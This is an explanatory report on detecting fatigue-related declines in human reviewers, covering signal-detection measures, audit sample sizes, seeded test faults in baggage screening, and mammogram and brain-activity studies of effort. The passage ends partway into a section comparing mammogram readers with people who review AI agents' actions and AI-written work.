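A stricter criterion and more frequent lapses now have the best support as general causes of missed signals. Researchers have found both causes in tasks with dots and arrows, in the laboratory and online, and results from the number-reading task show that lapses can increase even when people keep the same criterion. A fall in d' is less common, and lapses or an unsuitable model could explain several of the reported cases. However, the 1963 forced-choice results and the unexplained difference between Skinner's two experiments make it premature to conclude that d' never falls.

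The results count against the version of resource theory in which tired observers extract less information from each item they examine. A resource theorist could reply that people lapse more because their capacity has run down. The curves cannot test this because they show only how often people lapse. Gyles and colleagues list distraction, mind-wandering and very brief episodes of sleep as possible reasons. A quieter room might reduce distraction, but a reviewer who is falling asleep needs to go home.

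It is also unclear whether the same causes matter most after hours of work. The gap-judging and number-reading experiments lasted 20 minutes or less where their length is known, and they tested volunteers with little practice. A professional at the end of a shift has been awake for longer and knows the material far better. Measuring a curve for that person would require many faults of different strengths, but most review work contains few faults.

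## Whether an audit contains enough faults to show a decline

The shortage of faults affects even an auditor who only wants to know how many faults a reviewer catches. In a batch of 1,000 items with ten faults, the detection rate is calculated from only ten decisions. Accuracy uses all 1,000 decisions, but it mostly reflects how the reviewer treats the 990 sound items.

### Rising accuracy, worse review

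Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 items early in several shifts and another 1,000 late in those shifts. Each batch contains ten faulty items.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught, out of 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Sound items wrongly flagged, out of 990 | 50 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 97.7% |
| d' (with false alarm rates rounded to 5% and 2%) | 2.93 | 2.58 |

The reviewer makes 28 fewer mistakes overall in the late batch but misses three faults instead of one. Accuracy rises because the contribution from sound items grows from 94.0 to 97.0 percentage points, while the contribution from faulty items falls only from 0.9 to 0.7.

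Some employers might prefer the late result, with two more missed faults but 30 fewer false alarms, if they consider a missed fault less harmful than 15 false alarms. But the reviewer has become worse at telling faulty items from sound ones. With the early d', a reviewer who flagged only 2% of sound items would still have caught about eight of the ten faults.

An auditor could give faulty and sound items equal weight by averaging the detection rate and the share of sound items that the reviewer passes. This average, called balanced accuracy, falls from 92.5% to 84.0% in the example, so it does show the decline. However, half of it depends on just ten faulty items.

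### How many faults are enough

Ten faults give only a very rough estimate of a detection rate. A reviewer who always had an 80% chance of catching a fault would catch nine or more out of ten 38% of the time, and seven or fewer 32% of the time, so the drop from nine to seven could easily be luck. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, a reviewer who caught all ten faults early would have to catch five or fewer of ten later for the difference to be statistically significant. If the true detection rates were 90% and 70%, an audit of this size would have only about a 6% chance of finding a significant decline.

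This formula gives the approximate number of faulty items, n, that an audit needs in each period:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the early and late detection rates, and p̄ is their average. The value 1.96 gives the test a 5% chance of finding a change, in either direction, when detection has not changed. The value 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a real decline from p₁ to p₂.

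For a fall from 90% to 70%, p̄ is 0.8. The first product in the brackets is about 1.109 and the second about 0.460. The square of their sum is 2.46, and dividing by 0.2² gives 61.5, so the audit needs 62 faults per period.

| Fall in detection | Faulty items per period | All items per period at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 62 | 6,200 |
| 90% to 80% | 199 | 19,900 |

Detecting a decline half as large takes more than three times as many faults. A reviewer who checks 250 items each morning and 250 each afternoon would need about 25 working days to check 6,200 items in each half of the day, and about 80 to check 19,900. By then the reviewer may have gained experience, or the material may have changed.

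The auditor also needs to know which items were faulty. The faults the reviewer flagged are easy to confirm, but the missed ones are among the thousands of items the reviewer passed. Someone has to recheck those items, and that person can also tire and miss faults. The English mammogram researchers could wait for symptoms to reveal some of the missed cancers, but few employers have a similar way to find missed faults.

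### Measuring the same reviewers twice

The formula assumes that decisions are independent and that every fault in a period has the same chance of being caught. In a team, some reviewers might catch 95% of faults and others 75%. If different reviewers work early and late, an auditor may mistake a difference between them for fatigue. Measuring the same reviewers in both periods removes constant differences between them.

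But people also differ in how much they decline, and repeated measurement doesn't remove that variation. If each reviewer sees m faults per period and their true declines have a standard deviation of s, the approximate number of reviewers, k, is:

k = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s² + (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / m] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose reviewers fall from 90% to 80% on average. If everyone declined by the same amount, s would be zero and the team would need about 196 faults per period in total, almost the same as before. If declines instead had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an audit with ten faults per person in each period would need 28 reviewers and 280 faults per period. With 50 faults per person, it would need 12 reviewers but 600 faults per period. Even with unlimited faults it would need eight reviewers, and in practice slightly more, because it is hard to estimate from a small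 team how much people vary.

Testing a large team with a few faults per reviewer is therefore more efficient for finding out whether reviewers generally decline. It won't show which reviewers decline, because that requires enough faults for each person.

The auditor should also make the early and late faults equally hard to detect. One way is to give half the team one set of faults early and another late, and reverse the order for the other half. Then the effect of a harder late set can't be mistaken for fatigue, as it may have been in the chest CT data.

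### Artificial threats in real bags

An auditor who can't wait for enough real faults can add artificial ones. The correct answer for each seeded item is known, so nobody has to recheck thousands of items to find out whether the reviewer missed it. The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales quote Donald Broadbent's 1964 remark that people had often suggested adding artificial signals to help radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

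Many airports now use threat image projection, which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The system takes an X-ray image of a prohibited item, such as a gun, knife or bomb, from a library and projects it into the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the screener inspects the bag's image again without it. If not, staff examine the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.

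The second inspection matters because a bag with an artificial gun may also contain a real one. Seeding a contract with errors takes more care, because if the reviewer misses one, someone has to remove it before the parties sign.

The system records whether the screener detected each projected threat, which gives a detection rate. At the airport that Buser's team studied, it also counted rejected bags that contained no projected threat. But many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids, so the count did not give a false alarm rate. Without a false alarm rate, an auditor cannot calculate d' or the criterion, and screeners can improve their scores by rejecting more bags. Some systems instead insert complete images of prepared bags, with and without threats, so they can measure both rates.

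### How well the scores predict real detection

Buser and colleagues analysed four years of responses by 728 screeners to about 1.2 million projected threats. They first examined reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. About 100 threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, as long as the average detection rate stayed below 90%. The researchers recommend at least 0.8 for decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 159 to 324 threats, depending on the half-year.

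They then compared the scores with about 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to take prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of these items. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's projection score, the odds of passing a covert test were almost 1.5 times as high, which corresponds to a detection rate of roughly 85% rather than 79%. An earlier study, by Mitroff and colleagues in 2017, found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

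Projection scores can therefore separate stronger screeners from weaker ones, but they overstate how many real threats screeners find. Screeners detected projected threats more often than threats in the covert tests, so a screener who scores 90% will probably catch less than 90% of real threats.

This is also weaker support for using the scores to measure fatigue, because Buser's team averaged each screener's projection results over the half-year before and after each covert test. Such an average can predict who does well over a year without showing whose performance drops in the last ten minutes of a session. At five bags a minute and the airport's projection rate of 2.9%, a 20-minute session contains about three projected threats. One screener would need about 43 sessions to see 62 projected threats in each half of the session.

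Pooling many people's sessions makes the comparison easier. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a security research centre, describes a study of projection data in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. Seeded items can reveal a decline within a session if there are enough of them, but we can infer little about any one screener from a pooled result.

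### Common faults are easier to catch

Seeding makes faults more common, and people miss a smaller share of faults when faults are common. In the best-known demonstration for baggage, published by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2007, volunteers missed about 20% of the weapons when half of the bags contained one, and over 40% when 2% did. They also made more false alarms when weapons were more common. *Vigilance decrement*, a set of slides by Cain, illustrates the two conditions with 20 bags containing weapons in a stack of either 40 or 1,000.

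Researchers call this the prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People adopted a much stricter criterion when targets were rare, but their sensitivity (d') did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in criterion, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller than the average. The shift did not differ reliably between novices and professionals.

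A stricter criterion may not be the only reason people miss rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of these misses to mind wandering, based on an experiment with 60 people from the general population. If that is right, frequent seeded faults might improve detection partly by keeping reviewers' minds on the task.

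Either explanation creates a problem for an audit of fatigue. Tired people tend to become stricter about what they report as a fault and to lapse more often, and frequent faults may counteract both changes. Suppose an auditor adds 62 seeded faults to a batch of 1,000 items that already contains ten. The share of faulty items rises from 1% to about 7%, and with 199 seeded faults it would be about 17%. A reviewer's performance might hold steady at those rates but decline on an ordinary day, when faults are rarer.

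In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) tried heavy seeding to improve detection. Volunteers searched noisy images, 4% of which contained targets. The researchers then added enough images with known targets to raise prevalence to 44%, told the volunteers they had done so, and gave feedback on the added images. They compared this arrangement, with one person searching each real image, to one with two people searching each.

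In the first experiment, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to declare an image clear when seeded images were included, compared with 13.5 seconds when they were not. In the second, which used more realistic stimuli, detections and false alarms both increased while sensitivity (d') stayed about the same. The conditions also differed in how many people checked each image, so the result does not isolate the effect of prevalence. It still suggests that seeding can change how long people search and how readily they flag images, both of which an auditor of fatigue wants to measure.

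The remedy is to seed faults in few items, at the same rate early and late, and to leave the seeding on permanently so that audit days resemble other days. This makes the audit slow. With two seeded faults per 100 items, each period needs 3,100 items to include 62 faults. The reviewer who checks 250 items each morning and 250 each afternoon would need more than 12 working days to check that many, and about 40 days for 199 faults per period.

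Withholding item-by-item feedback might also reduce the distortion. Caruso and colleagues found that such feedback enlarges the shift towards a stricter criterion when targets are rare, probably because it repeatedly confirms that no target was present. But without it reviewers would learn about their mistakes later, and airports use threat projection partly to give feedback.

Another option is to use short bursts in which faults are common. Chen and Howe describe an experiment by Wolfe in which people searched 1,000 images at 2% prevalence, interrupted by ten blocks of 40 images at 50% prevalence with feedback. They missed no more targets in the 2% stretches than in the bursts, but they made more false alarms. The benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen items, so an auditor who placed one only at the end of a shift could make a tired reviewer look alert.

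The kind of fault also matters. In Wolfe's experiments, adding a common tool helped people find a rare tool, but a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Similarly, seeded spelling mistakes are unlikely to improve or measure how well a reviewer finds missing liability clauses. Some faults are so rare that even a good audit may leave them out. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* reports "disturbingly poor" detection of extremely rare items across millions of searches in a baggage-screening phone game.

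### Test items that look like tests

A reviewer who recognises an item as seeded can flag it without searching as they normally would. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked screeners to rate a sample of projected threats. About a third looked unrealistic, for instance because the projection left visible traces in the image. In a document, a seeded clause might stand out by its font or by a name that appears nowhere else in the contract.

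Test items that are obviously artificial may also fail to make real faults seem more common. A guide from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, suggests that it may not yet be possible to make projected threats realistic enough to have this effect. If so, the prevalence effect would distort the results less, but only because screeners treat test items differently from real threats, which is a worse problem for an audit.

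Even realistic items become familiar. The airport in Buser's study used two libraries of about 1,000 images each, showing every threat from four angles, and replaced at least 10% of the images a year. Screeners saw an average of 345 projections per half-year, so a screener would have seen each threat roughly four times in four years. Detection rose over that time, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned the images.

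Declines are also hard to detect when the seeded faults are easy to spot. If rested reviewers catch 99% of them and tired reviewers catch 97%, an audit needs 768 seeded faults per period to detect the difference with the same test and power as before. Tired reviewers miss three times as many faults, but a smaller audit would record too few misses to show this reliably.

Auditors can deal with this by inspecting new items for giveaways and replacing old ones, beginning with those that nearly everyone catches. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing items when average detection approaches 90%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library that represents the threats screeners have to find. Experts must spend time making new items, and replacing items makes scores harder to compare. If harder faults replace easy ones in June, detection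 will drop in July even if nobody is more tired. Keeping some old items lets the auditor check for this, though reviewers are most likely to recognize them.

Covert tests with real objects avoid most of the artificial look, and they also test hand searches and other parts of the job. But it is hard to run enough of them. The screeners in Buser's comparison averaged about 2.5 covert tests each over four years, against more than 1,000 projected threats. An auditor could use covert tests to check whether seeded items are realistic, and use the seeded items to compare early and late performance.

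### Checks that habit can pass

Some checks require no search. Railways have long checked that drivers are awake by requiring them to keep operating a pedal or to acknowledge signals at intervals. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which drivers learned to respond automatically, so they could keep satisfying the system even when their vigilance and awareness of the situation had deteriorated.

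Bosch and colleagues also tested 14 professional drivers in a simulator and six on a real train, before and after a tiring hour-long memory task. They expected the task to slow reactions and cause more missed activations of the dead man's handle, but behavioural measures showed no clear sign of fatigue in either setting. With so few drivers, the study could easily have missed a change, so the earlier research is better evidence that people can pass such checks out of habit.

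Office software has its own versions of the pedal, such as a box that reviewers tick to confirm that they have read a page. A tired reviewer can tick it without reading the page. A better check is a fault seeded in a place the reviewer can't predict. Finding it should require the same judgement as the job, as with a contradiction between two clauses, which no one can spot by reflex.

A check that uses difficult contradictions takes more work to prepare, takes up more of the reviewer's time, and gives slower answers than a simple alertness check. A railway system can respond within seconds when a driver fails to press the pedal, because an alert driver almost never fails. Even a rested reviewer will miss some difficult contradictions, so one miss is weak evidence of a decline, and the auditor still has to collect dozens of seeded faults from each period.

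## What flat accuracy with signs of fatigue can prove

An auditor who can't collect enough faults might look for physical signs of fatigue in the reviewer instead. People blink differently when they are sleepy, and a camera on the monitor can record this while they work. Two studies of British mammogram readers used such cameras, and in both the readers' eyelids showed signs of fatigue while their accuracy did not measurably change. These results don't show that the readers made up for their tiredness by trying harder, because neither study measured effort and neither had enough cases to rule out a worrying loss of accuracy.

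### Two hours of three-dimensional mammograms

Digital breast tomosynthesis produces a three-dimensional mammogram, which a reader examines as a stack of slices through the breast. Reading one takes about twice as long as reading an ordinary mammogram and may be more tiring.

*Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)* (Chen, Sudin and colleagues, 2023) analysed eyelid recordings from 23 readers. Each reader judged the same 40 cases in a different random order, which took 112 minutes on average. Nineteen of the cases (47.5%) were cancers. The researchers paused the session about every 40 minutes, typically for six minutes, to copy the recordings.

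The researchers counted a blink whenever the eyelids were no more than 4 mm apart. Blinks lasted 49 milliseconds on average during the first case and lengthened by 0.38 milliseconds per case, or about 15 milliseconds over the session. The shortest blinks became rarer, and those of 51 to 100 milliseconds became more common. Closures of more than half a second, which the researchers called microsleeps, did not increase. Accuracy showed no significant trend (p = 0.491). If accuracy had stayed level, chance would produce a trend at least this large about half the time.

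*Take a break* (Partridge, Taib and colleagues, 2023) compared readers with and without breaks, using 40 cases with the same share of cancers. Twenty-one readers had breaks, with a median length of 7.6 minutes, and 24 read straight through. The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random. Nearly all the readers with breaks came from three screening centres that took part early on, and those without came from three centres that joined later.

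The group with breaks and the group without them blinked similarly during the first ten cases. Over the whole session, blinks averaged 296 milliseconds without breaks and 286 with them, and the eyelids reopened more slowly without breaks (76 millimetres per second, compared with 82). Average accuracy was 87% in both groups.

The paper reports felt fatigue, on a scale from 0 to 100, as 44 without breaks and 33 with them, but it describes these figures in one place as differences and in another as levels after the session. Before reading, the group without breaks averaged 24 and the group with breaks averaged 32. If 44 and 33 are increases, both groups finished almost equally tired, at 68 and 65. If they are final levels, the group with breaks hardly became more tired.

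The eyelid results are also less consistent than they look. In earlier work, Partridge's team had analysed all 21 readers with breaks, many of whom had probably taken part in Chen's study. Yet in the new analysis, which detected blinks differently, this group's blinks did not lengthen significantly during the session. Whether a reader's eyelids show fatigue may therefore depend partly on how researchers process the recordings.

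### What 40 cases could have shown

Chen's team estimated how the odds of a correct answer changed with each case. The 95% interval ran from −0.014 to 0.029 on a logarithmic scale. Over the 39 steps from the first case to the last, this gives:

- lower end: e^(−0.014 × 39) ≈ 0.58
- upper end: e^(0.029 × 39) ≈ 3.1

Suppose the readers began at 87% accuracy, the average in Partridge's study, which is odds of about 6.7 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.58 gives 3.9 to 1, or just under 80% accuracy, and multiplying them by 3.1 gives about 95%. The data are therefore compatible with either a loss of seven or eight percentage points or a gain of about eight.

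The analysis of accuracy over time also combined cancers and harmless cases into one figure, so a drop in false alarms could have hidden a rise in missed cancers.

Partridge's figures weakly suggest a change of this kind. Among readers without breaks, the median detection rate was 100% in the first 20 cases and 90% in the last 20. Their false alarm rate fell from 16.6% to 13.1%, so their accuracy rose slightly, from 86.6% to 87.8%. Readers with breaks had a median detection rate of 92.3% in both halves. None of these changes was statistically significant. Each reader saw only nine or ten cancers in each half, so the drop from 100% to 90% (p = 0.09) means the typical reader went from missing none to missing one. Still, an auditor should not conclude that the readers without breaks maintained their detection rate. They missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms late in the session, as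 people do when their criterion becomes stricter.

The 24 readers without breaks made about 228 decisions on cancers in each half. If those decisions were independent, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of cancers caught from 95% to about 88%. If the share missed had doubled from 5% to 10%, the study would have had only about an even chance of finding a significant difference.

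The problem would have been far worse without the enriched set, because at a prevalence of 1% the same readers would have seen only about five cancers between them in each half. But people catch common faults more easily than rare ones, so steady accuracy on this set is weak evidence of steady accuracy in a clinic. Partridge and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the readers may have performed better because they knew researchers were watching.

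### Four explanations of flat accuracy

If the eyelids did show real fatigue, accuracy could have stayed flat for four reasons:

- No loss: the readers became sleepier, but not sleepy enough to affect their reading.
- Compensatory effort: their reading would have suffered, but they tried harder.
- A weak measure: their reading did suffer, and the test missed it.
- Practice: they got better at the task while fatigue made them worse, and the two effects cancelled out.

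Flat accuracy can have more than one explanation at once. A tired reviewer might lose a little vigilance, make up for most of the loss through effort, and take a test too small to detect the rest.

Partridge's team suggests that experience protected the readers, who had spent a median of ten years in their posts. The team cites a study by Bernstein and colleagues in which radiologists with up to five years' experience recalled more women with each hour of reading three-dimensional mammograms, while more experienced ones did not. This fits the idea that experts lose less when they tire, but experts might also be better at knowing when to concentrate harder, so the finding does not rule out extra effort as an explanation.

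Practice could have hidden fatigue even among experts, because the researchers had changed the experts' usual routine. Chen's readers reported their decisions aloud instead of entering them, and the best estimate was that their accuracy improved slightly during the session. Breaks can test this explanation, because a rest should remove some fatigue but not what people have learned. If practice had been hiding fatigue, Partridge's readers with breaks should have finished more accurate than those without. In the last 20 cases, readers with breaks averaged 86.7% and those without averaged 87.8%. This result doesn't support the practice explanation, but the groups were so small that a difference of several points in either direction could be chance.

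### Why longer blinks do not show effort

A sleepy person's eyelid tends to reopen slowly after a blink, so the eye stays closed for longer. Chen and colleagues cite a review by Cori and colleagues that found longer blinks with fatigue across many experiments and ways of measuring. They also cite a 2019 study of drivers whose blinks lengthened as their driving got worse, which means the drivers were not fully compensating for their sleepiness. Long blinks can therefore occur whether or not a person compensates, and they show only that the person may be fatigued.

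Chen's team also reports that longer blinks accompany higher mental workload. If so, a long blink could reflect sleepiness, demanding work or both, but it still would not show that the reader was making extra effort.

Divjak and Bischof proposed in 2009 that people fight tiredness with short bursts of rapid blinks, and Chen's team suggests that this could explain why blinks of 51 to 100 milliseconds became more common. But the readers' overall pattern does not look much like rapid blinking, because they tended to blink less often as the session went on and their very shortest blinks became rarer.

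Partridge's readers rated how tired they were, but those ratings don't show how hard the readers were trying. A tired person may be trying harder than before or may have stopped trying.

### What other bodily measures can add

A useful measure of effort would rise when people try harder and fall when they give up. Researchers have several candidate measures, but each also changes for reasons other than effort.

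Pupils widen when people think hard, as Mandrick's team found when they set participants harder sums. But pupils also respond to light, so they narrow when a reader moves from a dark image to a bright one, however hard the reader is thinking. A fair comparison would use the same images, or equally bright ones, early and late in a session.

Response times are easier to collect, but an average hides the difference between a person who becomes slightly slower on every item and one who usually keeps pace but occasionally drifts off. Chee, Chuah and colleagues (2006), in *Functional imaging of working memory following normal sleep*, separated the two by measuring the gap between people's slowest and fastest responses and counting responses that took more than half a second. They tested people hourly through a night without sleep, and both measures roughly followed how sleepy people felt. A growing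 gap suggests lapses and may mean that effort has failed or been withdrawn, but a steady gap cannot show that someone has added effort. In document review, the auditor would also have to account for some documents taking longer to read.

Heart rhythm seems to offer a more direct measure. In *Psychophysiological investigation of vigilance decrement* (2008), Pattyn and colleagues recorded people's heartbeats and breathing during a long visual search task with cues that sometimes directed attention to the wrong place. Responses slowed after 30 minutes. After an hour, wrong cues also began to slow people down more, but only when they had to direct their attention deliberately.

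Meanwhile, their hearts slowed and the rhythm varied more with their breathing, both signs of a calmer body. If they had been struggling to keep up, we would expect their bodies to become more aroused. They also described their experience as closer to boredom than to hard mental work. Pattyn and colleagues concluded that the task had demanded too little, as underload theories propose.

However, a falling heart rate does not prove that people are making less effort, because they may be nervous when an experiment begins and relax as they get used to it. Researchers can check for this by having a control group sit through the same session without a task, as several studies of blood flow in the brain did.

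### Blood flow during a long watch

In *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance*, Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman (2009) reviewed experiments by their own group, which favours resource theory. Active brain tissue produces more carbon dioxide, which widens the blood vessels and lets more blood through. An ultrasound probe in a headband can measure how fast blood moves through the artery that supplies most of each half of the brain.

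In one experiment, people judged the lengths of lines for 30 minutes. They detected fewer targets over time, and their blood flow slowed. Blood flow did not slow in people who looked at the same display without a task, so sitting still in front of a screen did not explain the change. The same pattern appeared in a 40-minute experiment, whether people watched flashes of light or listened to bursts of noise. False alarms also fell.

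Warm and colleagues interpret falling blood flow as a sign that mental resources are running down. But if active tissue draws more blood, flow should also fall when people simply stop trying. An experiment by Hitchcock and colleagues helps separate these two explanations. People watched for aircraft on a collision course, and some heard a voice say "look" shortly before each signal. When the warnings were perfectly reliable, people could relax between signals, and their detection stayed level for 40 minutes. For faint signals, this group also had the smallest drop in blood flow in the right half of the brain.

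The people with the least watching to do ended with the highest blood flow, which counts against the idea that blood flow just reflects how much work people are doing. The result fits resource theory, since these people could save their capacity for the moments that mattered. An underload theorist might reply that the warnings kept them engaged. The effect also appeared in only one of four combinations of brain hemisphere and signal strength.

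In a 12-minute version of the task, detections fell while blood flow and blood oxygen stayed level. Warm's team suggests that physiological declines may take longer to appear. Until someone explains this mismatch, an auditor cannot treat steady blood flow as evidence that detections have not fallen.

*Self-control enhances vigilance performance in temporally irregular tasks* (Mouloua, Helton and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Becker and colleagues that comes closer to the case of flat accuracy. People with high and low self-control performed about equally well, but blood flow in the brain declined only in those with low self-control. Similar scores can evidently accompany different changes in the brain. The result doesn't show that either group was compensating, because a decline in blood flow doesn't indicate increased effort.

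Mouloua's own experiment, with 29 people, makes lower brain activity harder to interpret. When signals came at irregular intervals, people with less activity in one part of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, were better at telling signals from non-signals. The researchers took this as a sign of efficiency. Lower activity may therefore indicate depletion, disengagement or skill, and other evidence is needed to tell which.

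The heart and blood-flow studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, bodily activity generally fell while performance got worse. Compensation would require effort to rise while performance stayed steady, and neither set of results shows that.

### A brain signal that rose as detection fell

Electrodes on the scalp can time the brain's response to an item to within thousandths of a second. In *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement*, Haubert, Walsh and colleagues (2018) recorded these responses while people watched for aircraft on a collision course. A new display appeared every two seconds for 40 minutes, and 3.3% of the displays contained a signal.

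Between the first and second halves, d' fell from 3.62 to 3.16 and people adopted a stricter criterion. An early brain response, between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds after each display appeared, grew larger. Since this response is usually stronger when people are attentive, Haubert and colleagues suggest that people were making an extra effort to concentrate. A later response, associated with deciding what an item is, became smaller and slower. People whose later response shrank more also tended to have larger drops in d' (r = 0.41).

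If the researchers are right about the early response, people can try harder and still get worse, so evidence of effort would not guarantee that compensation had worked. But the researchers did not report that people with a larger early response performed better, and an earlier experiment using a different task and a different part of the scalp found that the early response shrank with time. The researchers also acknowledge that the weaker late response could mean either that the task had become harder for people or that people had put in less effort.

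### Brain scans after a night without sleep

Sleep loss is a stronger test because it tires people more than an hour or two of watching does. Several researchers have found extra brain activity after sleep loss and called it compensation, although performance often fell anyway.

In *Altered brain response to verbal learning following sleep deprivation* (2000), Drummond and colleagues scanned young volunteers as they learned words after normal sleep and after 35 hours awake. The volunteers remembered fewer words without sleep. The researchers had expected less activity in the prefrontal cortex but found more, especially in people who felt sleepier. The parietal lobes were also active after sleep deprivation but not after normal sleep, and people with more parietal activity remembered more words.

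That link between activity and memory is better evidence of compensation than extra activity alone, because it suggests that the extra activity helped, though not enough to prevent a loss. A recall test would have revealed the effects of sleeplessness without a scanner.

Chee and Choo (2004), in *Functional Imaging of Working Memory after 24 Hr of Total Sleep Deprivation*, compared an easier task, remembering letters, with a harder one, shifting letters forward in the alphabet and remembering the results. After 24 hours awake, people responded more slowly on both tasks, but their performance held up better on the harder one. Prefrontal activity increased with task complexity. People may have compensated for lost sleep on the harder task, but their slower responses show that it still affected them.

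Two years later, Chee's team gave 26 people similar tasks and did not find the extra prefrontal activity. Accuracy on the simplest task fell from 95% after normal sleep to 87% after 24 hours awake and 85% after 35 hours. The drop varied greatly from person to person. The table shows the eight people whose accuracy fell least after 24 hours and the eight whose accuracy fell most.

| | Normal sleep | 24 hours awake | 35 hours awake |
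|---|---|---|---|
| Most resistant | 94.5% | 95.3% | 91.4% |
| Most vulnerable | 94.8% | 74.2% | 75.5% |

The researchers chose the groups by their results at 24 hours, so selection partly explains the flat score at that point. But the gap was still large at 35 hours, which selection alone is unlikely to explain.

The resistant people already had more prefrontal and parietal activity after normal sleep, when both groups performed equally well, so the difference did not begin as compensation for sleep loss. They may have had more capacity or a better way of doing the task. Someone who scanned them only after a sleepless night could easily have mistaken this lasting difference for extra effort.

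Chee and colleagues also list eight earlier analyses of brain activity after sleep loss. Frontal activity rose in two, fell in four and did not change in the other two. *The Common Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Human Long-Term Memory*, a 2022 review, describes frequent decreases and some increases in the prefrontal cortex.

Researchers have nevertheless used compensation to explain very different results. *Frontal Underactivation During Working Memory Processing in Adults* reports that people who had slept too little kept up their performance without the usual frontal activity. It suggests that other regions may have compensated, but the sensors covered only the front of the brain. In *Enhanced effective connectivity from the middle frontal gyrus to the parietal lobe*, sleep-deprived people had stronger connections between some regions and were worse at mentally rotating shapes, and the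 researchers again suggested compensation. If both results count as compensation, the idea has the same weakness as Hockey's model, which can explain either a steady score or a falling one.

### What would prove compensation

Suppose a contract reviewer looks exhausted by late afternoon but still catches 90% of seeded faults. To show that effort kept accuracy from falling, researchers would have to rule out the other explanations.

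To show that fatigue caused no meaningful loss of accuracy, researchers would need a test that could have detected one. If they decide that a fall of five percentage points in the detection rate would matter, the 95% confidence interval for the change has to exclude a fall that large, and a non-significant result is not enough. With a true detection rate of 90% in both periods being compared, they would need about 565 faults in each period for an 80% chance of excluding such a fall. They should also let reviewers practise before the test until they stop improving, so that learning can't hide the effects of fatigue.

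To show that tired reviewers stay accurate by trying harder, a study would have to find a rise in effort on a measure other than the score. It could test one group after hours of work and another after hours of rest, giving both the same documents and the same amount of practice. A higher heart rate in the tired group would be more convincing evidence of effort if that group also reported trying harder and if the rise disappeared when they stopped reviewing.

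That extra effort would also have to help maintain accuracy. Comparing different people could mislead, because those who struggle most may try hardest and still do worst, making effort look useless or harmful. Others may have more ability, like Chee's resistant group. It would be better to compare the same tired person at times of greater and lesser effort, or to change effort directly by rewarding people for finding faults.

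Finally, the tired reviewer should have less capacity to spare. Researchers can test this by adding a second task, such as listening for a tone, or by making people work faster. A reviewer who is already using extra effort to keep up should run out of capacity sooner than a rested one. These invented detection rates show the expected pattern:

| | Contracts only | Contracts and a second task |
|---|---|---|
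| Rested | 90% | 88% |
| Tired | 90% | 75% |

Adding a second task lowers a rested reviewer's accuracy by two percentage points and a tired reviewer's by 15. The 13-point difference is evidence of an impairment that accuracy on one task alone doesn't show. If fatigue had no effect, the two drops should be about the same. The tired reviewer's fall from 90% to 75% would prove little without the rested comparison, because two tasks are usually harder than one.

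Researchers would have to score the second task as well, or a tired reviewer could stay accurate on the contracts by ignoring the tones. They would also have to make the combined work hard enough, because a second task that is too easy might wake people up instead of using up their capacity. Chee and Choo's sleep-deprived volunteers did relatively better on the harder task, and underload theorists would expect extra stimulation to help a bored reviewer.

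Speeding up the work can test whether extra effort is hiding fatigue, without adding a second task. In a study by Buser's team, airport screeners' detection declined during longer sessions only when they had to inspect many bags per minute, which fits part of the expected pattern. But the researchers did not show that screeners were making more effort at the slower pace, so the result could also mean that fatigue develops only when work is fast.

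Even if every decision were independent, a convincing test of spare capacity would need about 220 faults in each of the four conditions, or 880 in total, to detect the 13-point difference in the table with 80% power. With two seeded faults per 100 items, that means 44,000 items, which is too many for most audits but possible for a research team working with many reviewers.

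## Auditing people who review the output of AI systems

Many people now check the work of AI systems as part of their jobs, unlike the radiologists, screeners and students in these studies. Some approve the actions of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps, for instance by running commands on a computer. Others check code or text that an AI has written. Like the people in the studies, these reviewers look for occasional faults in a long stream of items, so they may well tire in similar ways. But their working conditions differ from a radiologist's in ways that affect how much of the earlier evidence an auditor can use.

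### How the jobs compare

The table shows typical conditions, with English mammogram reading for comparison.

| | Mammograms | Agent's actions | AI-written code | AI-written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Reader decides | Requests interrupt other work | Reviewer decides, but a queue builds up | Often a quota |
| Prevalence of faults | About 1% | Unknown, serious ones probably rare | Varies by project | Varies by subject |
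| Feedback | Regular reviews of missed cancers | Only if someone notices damage | Bugs may surface weeks later | Occasional complaints |
| Difficulty | Seeing a faint sign | Foreseeing what a command will do | Understanding effects on other code | Checking claims against a source or rule |
| Machine's recommendation | None | The request itself | The code, often with an AI's review of it | The text, sometimes with a score |

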